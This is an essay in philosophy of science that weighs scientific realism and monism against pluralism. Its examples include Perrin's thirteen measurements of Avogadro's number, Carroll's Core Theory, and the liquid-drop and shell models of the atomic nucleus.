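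Laudan's list shows that success doesn't guarantee truth, but success may still be good evidence of truth. The philosopher Peter Lewis made this point in 2001, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a calculation. Suppose that only 20 theories in 1,000 are true, that every true theory succeeds, and that 5% of the false ones succeed by luck. Then 49 false theories succeed, so only 20 of the 69 successful theories, or 29%, are true. Most of the successful theories are false because so many theories were false in the first place. Success still raises a theory's chance of being true from 2% to 29%. If half of all theories were true, 95% of the successful ones would be true.

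So Laudan's list is compatible with a strong link between success and truth. To use that link, however, realists need to know roughly what share of theories is true, and nobody does. Moti Mizrahi tried to address this by picking 40 theories at random from a collection of 124. Scientists still accepted 72% of them and had abandoned only 15%. But these counts don't settle whether the theories scientists accept today will last, which is what the dispute is about.

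### Crediting the parts that did the work

In the 1990s Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos gave realists a better reply by claiming truth only for the parts of a theory that produced its successes. Peter Vickers has since proposed a test for identifying parts that don't deserve credit. If a hypothesis helped produce a prediction only because it implies a weaker claim that would have been enough, only the weaker claim deserves credit. For example, "light is a vibration of the ether" implies "light travels as a wave", and the bright spot follows from the weaker claim alone.

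Fresnel also worked out how much light a surface reflects. When light hits a pane of glass head-on, the share that the first surface reflects is

((n − 1)/(n + 1))²,

where n is the factor by which glass slows light down. For ordinary glass n is about 1.5, so the share is 4%. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electric and magnetic fields gives the same formula, and so does modern physics, although the ether has gone. In 1900 Henri Poincaré concluded from this case that what survives a change of theory is the equations, while the pictures that go with them are replaceable. The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann thought that some claims about things, such as atoms, might survive as well. He added that if history gives reason to distrust every hypothesis, it also gives reason to distrust the equations.

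Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, suspects that realists rely on hindsight to pick out the parts of an old theory that worked. They use today's theories to decide both what the old theory got right and what made it successful, so the two answers are bound to match. Psillos replies that one can find the sources of a theory's success without looking at its successor. Einstein, for example, knew which of Mercury's movements Newton's law explained before he had a theory to replace that law.

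Stanford's own argument against realism concerns "unconceived alternatives", theories that nobody has thought of yet. Scientists often choose a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they have considered. Charles Darwin thought that children resemble their parents because the organs of the body send tiny particles to the reproductive cells. He seems never to have considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. Stanford finds similar blind spots in the work of two later students of heredity, Francis Galton and August Weismann, and sees no reason to think that today's scientists are free of them.

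Anjan Chakravartty argues that a sufficiently selective realist can answer both Stanford and Laudan. If the parts of a theory that the realist credits are the ones that will survive, it doesn't matter that nobody has yet imagined the theory they will survive in. But those parts are hard to pick out in advance. According to Laudan, Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in physics. He might have been more cautious if he had applied Vickers's test, which can be used on a current theory and asks whether a weaker claim would be enough. But Vickers worries that someone who keeps weakening claims will be left with only the equations. That would still be a kind of convergence, though on much less than a complete account.

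### Many routes to one number

Monists have stronger evidence in the agreement between independent methods, which impressed Peirce in the case of light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Unity of Science* (2007), the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell used the term "consilience" for cases where different kinds of facts lead separately to the same cause, and he treated consilience as an argument that the cause is real.

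The best-known example comes from the French physicist Jean Perrin. Around 1900, many scientists still regarded atoms as a convenient fiction. Perrin set out to measure Avogadro's number, N, roughly the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen.

In one experiment, Perrin mixed tiny resin grains of equal size into water and counted them at different heights through a microscope. For every 100 grains at the lowest level, he found 47 at a level 30 micrometres higher, 22.6 at 60 micrometres and 12 at 90. Their number roughly halved every 30 micrometres. Oxygen thins out with height in the same way, but at room temperature it takes about 5.4 kilometres to halve. This halving distance is inversely proportional to a particle's weight. Since 5.4 kilometres is 180 million times 30 micrometres, each grain must weigh about 180 million times as much in water as an oxygen molecule weighs. Perrin could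 calculate a grain's weight in water from its size and density, which gave him the weight of an oxygen molecule and therefore the number of molecules in 32 grams of oxygen.

His book *Les Atomes* (1913) gives thirteen values of N from different phenomena. Here are seven of them:

| Phenomenon | N, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | 6.2 |
| Grains thinning out with height | 6.83 |
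| Random movements of grains | 6.88 |
| Radiation from hot bodies | 6.4 |
| Helium given off by radium | 6.4 |
| Blue of the sky | 6.0 |
| Cloudiness of fluids near their critical point | 7.5 |

All thirteen values lie between 6.0 and 7.5. Thirteen unrelated numbers drawn at random from a tenfold range, uniformly on a logarithmic scale, would fall this close together about once in 100 billion tries. Perrin's results, together with Einstein's theory of the grains' movements, persuaded one leading sceptic after another.

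The methods weren't fully independent, because several relied on the same theory of heat. They also tended to err in the same direction. Eleven of Perrin's thirteen values are above the modern value of 6.022, and the average of all thirteen is almost 10% too high. The agreement therefore made the number look more accurate than it was, but that hardly weakens the case that there are molecules to count. Anyone who suggests that the truth is some alternative nobody has thought of yet has to explain why calculations from the colour of the sky and from the decay of radium give nearly the same number.

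Perrin's results are better evidence that inquiry converges on an answer than that it converges on a model. In 1913 physicists could agree on how many atoms are in a gram of hydrogen while disagreeing about the atom's internal structure.

### Explanations that lead downwards

In *Dreams of a Final Theory* (1992), Steven Weinberg argued for another kind of convergence, that of explanations. Chalk is white because its molecules don't strongly absorb light of any visible colour. This is due to the energies their electrons can have, which follow from quantum mechanics and the forces between charged particles. Those forces follow from the theory of elementary particles. Someone who asks why the Sun shines, and keeps asking why, ends up at the same few laws. Weinberg inferred that all such chains of explanation probably have a common source, a final theory that no deeper theory explains. He didn't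 expect this theory to end science or help forecast storms.

Many explanations also need history, as Weinberg accepted. Chalk cliffs exist because small sea creatures left their shells on the seabed, and no law of physics implies that this had to happen. A more serious doubt is whether the chains of explanation end. They could go on forever, each law resting on a deeper one, or they could stop at several laws with nothing in common. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (2024) questions whether the large always depends on the small. The Gödelian objections discussed earlier don't rule out a final theory of this kind, but the convergence of explanations so far is only inductive evidence for one.

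### A final account of a limited domain

Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, makes the narrower claim that physicists already know all the physical laws that underlie everyday life. These laws form the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity for places where gravity is weak. Everyday life, in Carroll's sense, includes chemistry, biology, technology and sunlight, but not black holes or the early universe.

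The Core Theory is an effective field theory, so it comes with a cutoff, an energy above which nobody should rely on it. Physicists have tested it on individual particles at energies up to about 100 billion electronvolts (eV). Chemical reactions involve a few eV per particle, and even the nuclear reactions in the Sun involve less than 100 million eV. Carroll sets the upper limit of everyday life at a billion eV to be safe, still only a hundredth of the tested limit. The effects of unknown physics above the cutoff should shrink rapidly at lower energies, so they should be negligible in chemistry. Newton's law of gravity had no cutoff, so before Einstein nobody could have known where it would fail.

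Any unknown particle that played a part in living things would have to interact with the particles in ordinary atoms. A principle called crossing symmetry implies that physicists should then be able to create it by colliding electrons with their antiparticles. Experimenters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used such collisions to measure the number of kinds of neutrino, or of anything that interacts as weakly. They got 2.984, with an uncertainty of 0.008, and physicists already know of three. This rules out unknown particles with masses below about 40 billion eV that interact with ordinary matter at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos interact so weakly that, of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, only about one affects an atom. Heavier particles may exist, but they would be too rare to matter. Other experiments rule out any unknown force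 stronger than gravity at distances above a tenth of a millimetre.

If Carroll is right, the Core Theory is final only within a limited domain. Physicists may replace it with a deeper theory, but the new theory will have to give almost the same results at everyday energies. In the same way, a flat plan of a town remained accurate after people discovered that the Earth is round. Even within its domain, the Core Theory is not quite exact, and it is complete only as a list of particles, forces and the rules they follow. Carroll says it would be ludicrous to claim that physicists therefore understand psychology or economics.

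The reason Carroll's claim is so secure is also a problem for Weinberg's hope. Very different underlying theories, including some in which space is not continuous, would all look like a field theory at low energies. Weinberg himself set out the assumptions from which this seems to follow. The similarity at low energies lets Carroll ignore the underlying theory, but it also means experiments at those energies can't show which underlying theory is right.

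Carroll admits that there are loopholes. For example, a force might arise when particles are arranged as a brain but not when the same particles make up a melon. Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, objects that there is virtually no direct evidence about whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. Carroll answers that anyone who thinks the theory fails there should specify how its equations change and deal with the consequences for principles such as the conservation of energy. That is a reasonable demand, but meeting it would not test the theory in a working brain.

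### Lasting results without certainty

Carroll claims to have good reasons, not a proof. Norton argues in *Inductive Fallibilism in small-e empiricism* (2025) that science never offers more than good reasons, and that this is no cause for alarm. At each stage of a science, some well-supported results are false, and nobody can yet tell which. Scientists later correct these errors and make new ones. Norton imagines a "Library of Truth" that contains every fact about the world of which people are absolutely certain, and the library is empty.

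Many results nevertheless survive every later correction. Norton's examples include John Dalton's atomic theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron and Sadi Carnot's founding principles of thermodynamics. Norton argues that such discoveries often came from methods that have proved unreliable elsewhere. Carnot, for instance, was wrong about what engines do with heat, yet physicists still accept his conclusion that no engine can be more efficient than a reversible one working between the same two temperatures.

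Norton also discusses a puzzle about lotteries that helps to explain how a science can be both reliable and bound to need revision. In a large lottery, people have excellent reason to believe of each ticket that it will lose, but they know that one will win. Now suppose that a science contains 1,000 independent results, each with a 99.9% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is

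0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

A person could sensibly rely on any one of these results and still bet that the science contains at least one mistake. The more a model covers, the less likely it is that all of it is final, even if nearly every part will last.

### What survives complexity and self-reference

Neither complexity nor self-reference counts against there being one correct account, because a world can be exactly one way even if it is too complicated to summarise and impossible to survey from inside.

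Both premises limit what people can know. Breuer's theorem implies that no one inside the universe can have a complete record of its present state, and Wolpert's implies that even a united body of inquirers can't reliably answer a certain question about their own answer. Peirce could fairly reply that once they had answered, anyone could see what the answer was. Neither theorem shows that the laws of nature are out of reach, so Weinberg's final theory remains possible and Carroll's claim about everyday life is unaffected.

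The hope that people will know when they have found the final account fails for a different reason. They can be sure of a general law only if they can check every case, and this would be true even in a simple world that they could study from outside. Someone who has seen only black ravens can't be certain that the next one will be black, even though ravens are simple enough to describe and don't change colour when counted.

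Monists still need a reason to think that the right answers to different questions will fit together. Perrin's methods converged because he used them all to answer the same question. A physicist who studies the currents in a lake and a biologist who studies its fish are answering different questions, and their accounts could each become as accurate as anyone could wish without ever merging into one.

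## The case for lasting plurality, and whether it refutes itself

Scientists often use several models of one thing for a while and then combine them. Astronomers studying an object that gives off radio waves may model each of its puzzling features separately and later join the models into one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Monists expect this, so to oppose them, pluralists need cases where the models will never merge, and a reason why they won't.

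Biological species are one candidate for lasting plurality. Many biologists count organisms as one species if they can breed with one another, but this test doesn't work for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing. Biologists also sort organisms by ancestry, by form or by their role in an ecosystem, and the resulting groups don't always match. Some pluralists trace such differences to the complexity of the world, and others to the different interests of researchers. If interests are the only reason, a monist could still include all the facts about ancestry, form and ecology in one account, and add that biologists use the word "species" in several ways.

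### One lake, many causes

Mitchell argues in *Why integrative pluralism?* that complexity makes it unlikely that general theories in biology can be unified, but that scientists can still combine partial models case by case. One model attributes the division of labor in honeybee and ant colonies to genetic differences among workers. These differences are large in honeybee colonies but negligible in most ant colonies, so the model often won't apply to ants. Such a model describes what a single cause would do if nothing interfered, so models of different causes don't conflict until someone applies them to the same colony and has to work out the causes' joint effect.

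Sometimes the effects of separate causes can simply be added, as when a physicist adds the electric and gravitational forces on a charged particle to find its motion. Adding fails for slime moulds, whose cells live separately while food is plentiful but gather in tens of thousands when it runs out. Some of the cells then form a stalk that holds up the others, which become spores. Mitchell's most complicated case is a project to predict how zebra mussels, pollution and fishing affect the fish of Lake Erie. It covers more than thirty groups of organisms, and it can't rely on lake-wide averages because plankton respond nonlinearly to the light, warmth and nutrients around them. A model that works for Lake Erie may not work for another lake.

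Mitchell also says there is only one "true" integrated explanation for honeybees, and one for leaf-cutting ants. Ross (2025), in *Pluralism, Truth and Synthesis*, reports that stricter pluralists call this view "modest", and suggests "cryptomonist" as a clearer name. The name seems fair. Mitchell gives good reasons to doubt that one general model could cover every lake, but each lake might still have a single right account.

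### Laws that hold in patches

Nancy Cartwright's pluralism is about the world itself. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she argues that the laws of physics may hold only in some places. Newton's laws work for orderly systems, such as a weight on a spring shielded from disturbance. Cartwright thinks it takes faith to believe that they also govern a banknote blowing around a windy square, an example she borrows from the philosopher Otto Neurath. She thinks mechanics may have no correct model of the banknote, whereas most physicists would say that the calculation is too hard.

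In 2003 the philosophers Lawrence Sklar and Carl Hoefer each defended universal laws against Cartwright. Sklar accepted that scientists need many concepts and methods to describe nature, but saw good reason to think that the basic laws of physics hold everywhere. Hoefer defended the belief that exact, universal laws exist, whether or not physicists have found them.

A simple experiment supports them. In a jar with no air, a banknote falls as fast as a coin. As an experimenter gradually lets air in, the banknote falls more and more slowly, and physicists can measure the drag and calculate much of it. If mechanics stopped applying somewhere between the empty jar and the windy square, there should be some sign of where it stopped, and nobody has found one. Cartwright could answer that physicists have tested only conditions they can control. But failure to predict the banknote's path is not evidence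 for a patchy world, because even an exact and simple law can produce behaviour that is very hard to predict, as rule 30 does.

Mitchell takes a position between the two sides. She accepts that every physical event has physical causes, but denies that any one theory can represent them all, because a theory doesn't include the local circumstances. Weinberg could agree, since he never expected a final theory to supply the history of the chalk cliffs.

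### Inexact words and inexact laws

Cartwright questions how widely the laws apply, while Teller, in *Rise, and (Impending) Fall of Physics Fundamentalism*, doubts that any known law is exact. Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, ignores relativity. Quantum field theories assume flat space-time, although general relativity implies that matter curves it. General relativity, in turn, doesn't fit with quantum principles. Teller concludes that these theories give better predictions than Newton's but are, strictly speaking, just as false.

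In *Pan-Perspectival Realism Explained and Defended*, Teller extends this to ordinary words. "John is six feet tall, precisely" is false of nearly everyone, while "John is six feet tall, close enough" may be true. People can swap error for vagueness, but they can't get rid of both. Teller thinks the world is too complicated for a word to pick out exactly one thing. A rock has no sharp edge, so there is no fact about exactly which atoms belong to it. "Mass" also fails to pick out one thing, because it means different things in Newton's mechanics, in relativity and in quantum field theory.

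Inexact models can clash. In fluid mechanics, physicists treat water as a continuous substance, and in statistical mechanics they treat it as separate particles. Teller says water can't be both, but the two models don't contradict each other if people read them properly. Water is very like a continuous substance in some ways and very like a collection of particles in others.

Teller has a strong case that current models are inexact. He presents it as a claim about limited human powers and a very complicated world, so it leaves open whether an exact account exists. It is also weak evidence against there being only one such account. Physicists can use the particle model of water to explain why water flows like a continuous substance, and why it stops doing so in a channel a few molecules wide, but they can't use the continuous model to explain the particles. A monist can therefore regard the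 continuous model as an approximation to the particle model.

### Models as points of view

In 2006 the philosopher Ronald Giere compared scientific models to colour vision. Most people have three kinds of colour-sensitive cell in their eyes, but a few see only differences in brightness. As Ross explains the argument, a rug with a red pattern on a green background may look plain to someone who sees only brightness. Giere denied that either this person or someone who sees the pattern is mistaken. Some birds have four kinds of cell, so even ordinary human colour vision is limited compared with theirs.

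Giere thought the same was true of instruments and theories. The Milky Way looks one way through an optical telescope and another through an infrared one, and he thought it has no appearance apart from these. In a passage that Teller quotes, Giere says that scientists can claim only that, according to a well-confirmed theory, "the world seems to be roughly such and such".

The philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy objects that some models differ more seriously than two views of a rug, which can look patterned to one person and plain to another. Astronomers cannot photograph the Milky Way from outside, so they reconstruct its shape by computer. Two popular reconstructions fit the data extremely well but disagree about the galaxy's main parts, and the galaxy can't both have and lack a spiral arm in the same place. Ruphy resolves the conflict by treating the reconstructions as models of imaginary galaxies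 that resemble the real one in certain respects.

Colour vision is also an awkward example for a pluralist. A physicist can measure how much light of each wavelength comes off the rug, and then use the chemistry of each viewer's eyes to calculate how they will respond. Giere would say that this physics is one more point of view, but someone can use it to explain both viewers' points of view.

### Two pictures of the atomic nucleus

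Nuclear physics seems to offer pluralists a better example. In 2011 the philosopher Margaret Morrison pointed out that physicists had more than thirty models of the atomic nucleus, with conflicting assumptions about what it is like. Peierls (1959), in *The Atomic Nucleus*, had already described how different approaches suggested different pictures of the nucleus, including a drop of liquid and a set of shells.

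A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, which physicists call nucleons. In the liquid-drop model, nucleons cling to their neighbours like molecules in a drop of water. The energy needed to pull the nucleus apart, in MeV, is then roughly

15.75A − 17.8R² − 0.711Z²/R − 23.7(N − Z)²/A,

where Z is the number of protons, N is the number of neutrons, A is their total and R is the cube root of A. The first term is large because every nucleon attracts its neighbours. The second allows for nucleons at the surface, which have fewer neighbours, and the third for the electric repulsion between protons. The last is a penalty for having unequal numbers of protons and neutrons.

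For uranium-238, which has 92 protons and 146 neutrons, the formula gives 1,803 MeV, and the measured value is 1,802. The model also explains why such a nucleus can split. Stretching the drop enlarges its surface, which takes energy, but it also moves the protons apart, which releases energy. In a heavy nucleus the release can be large enough for the drop to break in two.

The formula does worse for lead-208, which has 82 protons and 126 neutrons. It gives 1,624 MeV, while the measured value is 1,636. Nuclei are unusually stable when they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons. *Shell model* calls these the magic numbers, and lead-208 has two of them. In the shell model, each nucleon moves in its own orbit under the average pull of all the others. The orbits fall into groups called shells, and a nucleus with full shells is especially stable. The simplest version of the model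 gives the wrong numbers after 20: 40, 70 and 112. In 1949 Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen got the right ones by assuming that a nucleon's energy depends strongly on whether its spin lines up with its orbit. The shell model also accounts for the spin and magnetism of many nuclei, which the drop model cannot explain.

The two pictures seem incompatible because nucleons in a liquid should collide all the time, while nucleons in shells cross the nucleus almost without colliding. The Pauli principle partly reconciles them. LibreTexts' *Nuclear Models* states it as the rule that no two nucleons can occupy the same quantum state. In an undisturbed nucleus, most collisions would knock nucleons into states that other nucleons already fill, so those collisions can't happen. Nucleons can therefore attract each other strongly and still move almost independently. In the 1950s Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson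 combined the two pictures in a model of nucleons moving inside a drop with a vibrating surface.

Combining two pictures of the nucleus is easier than deriving both from the forces between nucleons. Sun, Ekström and colleagues (2024), in *Multiscale physics of atomic nuclei from first principles*, derived much of both for neon. This is difficult because the energies differ so much. Each nucleon contributes about 8 MeV to the binding of a nucleus, while the slow, drop-like rotation of the whole nucleus involves only a fraction of an MeV. Sun and colleagues started from a stretched nucleus and calculated the short-range effects that supply most of the binding. They then combined versions of the nucleus pointing in every direction to find how it rotates. Their results agreed with the available measurements for neon-20 to neon-30, within the theory's error bars. They also found that neon-30 can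 be either round or stretched, although its magic number of neutrons should make it round.

These calculations rely on an effective field theory whose constants physicists fit to data, rather than deriving the forces directly from the theory of quarks. By 2024 physicists had calculated lead-208 in a similar way, but lead-208 is easier because it is round. Stretched nuclei as heavy as uranium were still out of reach. To find out which parts of the forces stretch a nucleus, Sun and colleagues had to build a fast, simplified approximation of their own calculation and run it with millions of different settings.

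The liquid-drop and shell models of the nucleus now look like two approximations to one quantum system, so the nucleus is no longer a good example of models that nobody can ever reconcile. It still illustrates why people keep several models, since the drop formula takes a minute with a pocket calculator and explains why uranium splits.

### Whether science needs rivals to agree

Ross defends a kind of monism that does not depend on such successes. His main example is the period from about 1920 to 1950, when biologists joined genetics to Darwin's theory of evolution. R. A. Fisher explained adaptation almost entirely by natural selection, while Sewall Wright explained it by a shifting balance between selection and other forces, including chance. The two men argued, though a pluralist could say they had no need to because they were emphasising different causes. Ross thinks such arguments lead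 scientists to improve their own theories and examine their rivals' more carefully.

Ross finds that the scientists of this period treated different approaches as conflicting until they had a reason to think otherwise, whereas pluralists advise the opposite. He thinks science is objective because of the pursuit of truth and the friction that comes with it, not because of plurality. He calls this methodological monism. On this view, scientists should assume that different accounts of the same thing are connected and try to find out how, though success isn't guaranteed. The biologists of the period never brought their whole subject under one theory.

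Friction needs at least two approaches, so Ross's explanation also relies on plurality, at least for a time. And advice to look for a connection is not evidence that one exists. Hasok Chang has argued that chemists would have discovered chemical potential energy much earlier if some had kept working on the phlogiston theory. But David Hull, reviewing the 2006 collection *Scientific Pluralism*, guesses that science would slow down appreciably if scientists became more pluralistic, and nobody can rerun history to test either claim.

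### Is "there is no final model" a final claim?

Pluralists seem to believe that only their own view of pluralism is correct, which Hull's review describes as being monistic about pluralism. Similarly, someone who says there is no final model seems to be offering one. Whether this is a contradiction depends on what the person denies.

| Claim | Does it refute itself? |
|---|---|
| No model of a complex system is complete | No. The claim isn't a complete model of a complex system |
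| Some natural processes have more than one correct account | No. The claim is about accounts, and isn't an account of a natural process |
| No statement is exactly true | Yes. If it were exactly true, it would be an exception to itself |
| Any statement may need revision | No. This one may need revision too |

A claim about models can be exact and permanent without being a complete model of anything. Similarly, "There is no largest prime number" is permanently true, though it leaves out nearly everything about numbers. Box's slogan that all models are wrong is riskier, because it can't be right if it counts as a model of models. Restricting it to models of things like factories and the weather would avoid the problem.

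Cilliers (2005), in *Complexity, Deconstruction and Relativism*, gives a different answer. He considers Jürgen Habermas's charge against Jacques Derrida, that anyone who argues against reason has to use reason to do it. Cilliers admits that "we can never have complete knowledge of complex systems" looks like the kind of absolute statement it rules out. But he thinks testing claims for this sort of self-contradiction is a bad test, because it favours boasts over modest claims. "When I am rational I will always be right" passes, he says, while "perhaps some sentences are not perfectly clear" has trouble passing. Such a test can't be much use for thinking about complex things.

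This answer is unconvincing. The test only detects contradictions, so a boast can pass it and still be false. The modest sentence also passes, because it can be perfectly clear even if other sentences are not. Cilliers then concedes more than he needs to by accepting that some such tension is inevitable. He claims only that people cannot know everything about a complex system, and they can know this limit without knowing everything about one. He himself says that people can make "clear, testable assertions" about such systems.

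Cilliers's preference for neural networks doesn't commit him to a final model either, since people can rank models without having one. Van Der Merwe, who sees a contradiction here, considers three replies that Cilliers might make:

- Neural networks are best only by today's standards. Van Der Merwe answers that quantum theory would then be no better than astrology. But a standard can be open to revision and still separate the two, because physicists' predictions come true far more often.
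- Neural networks suit problems that people can solve with enough effort, and Cilliers's warnings apply to deeper kinds of complexity. Van Der Merwe answers that Cilliers and his followers reject sharp divisions of this sort.
- Contradictions are acceptable and even illuminating. Van Der Merwe answers that no claim could then be more right than another. This is his best point, since someone who accepts contradictions can hardly complain that monism contradicts the evidence.

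### Pluralism without relativism

Pluralists usually deny that their view is a form of relativism. Mitchell writes that not all explanations are equally good, and Cilliers writes that "limited" knowledge is not the same as "any" knowledge. But Ross argues that leading pluralists can't separate the two views. If each scientific community judges its models by its own aims and values, nobody outside the community can say that it has failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes the distinction as unclear, because many relativists accept that each context has standards.

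Communities with different aims can still share many standards. In the 1920s most physicists thought that a nucleus was made of protons and electrons. A nitrogen-14 nucleus would then contain 14 protons and 7 electrons, or 21 particles. Each has a spin of ½, and an odd number of halves can't add up to a whole number. But measurements showed that the spin of nitrogen-14 is 1. After James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, physicists could describe the nucleus as 7 protons and 7 neutrons, and 14 halves can add up to 1. Physicists who like the drop model and those who prefer the shell model agree that the older model was wrong, and neither group keeps it as another point of view.
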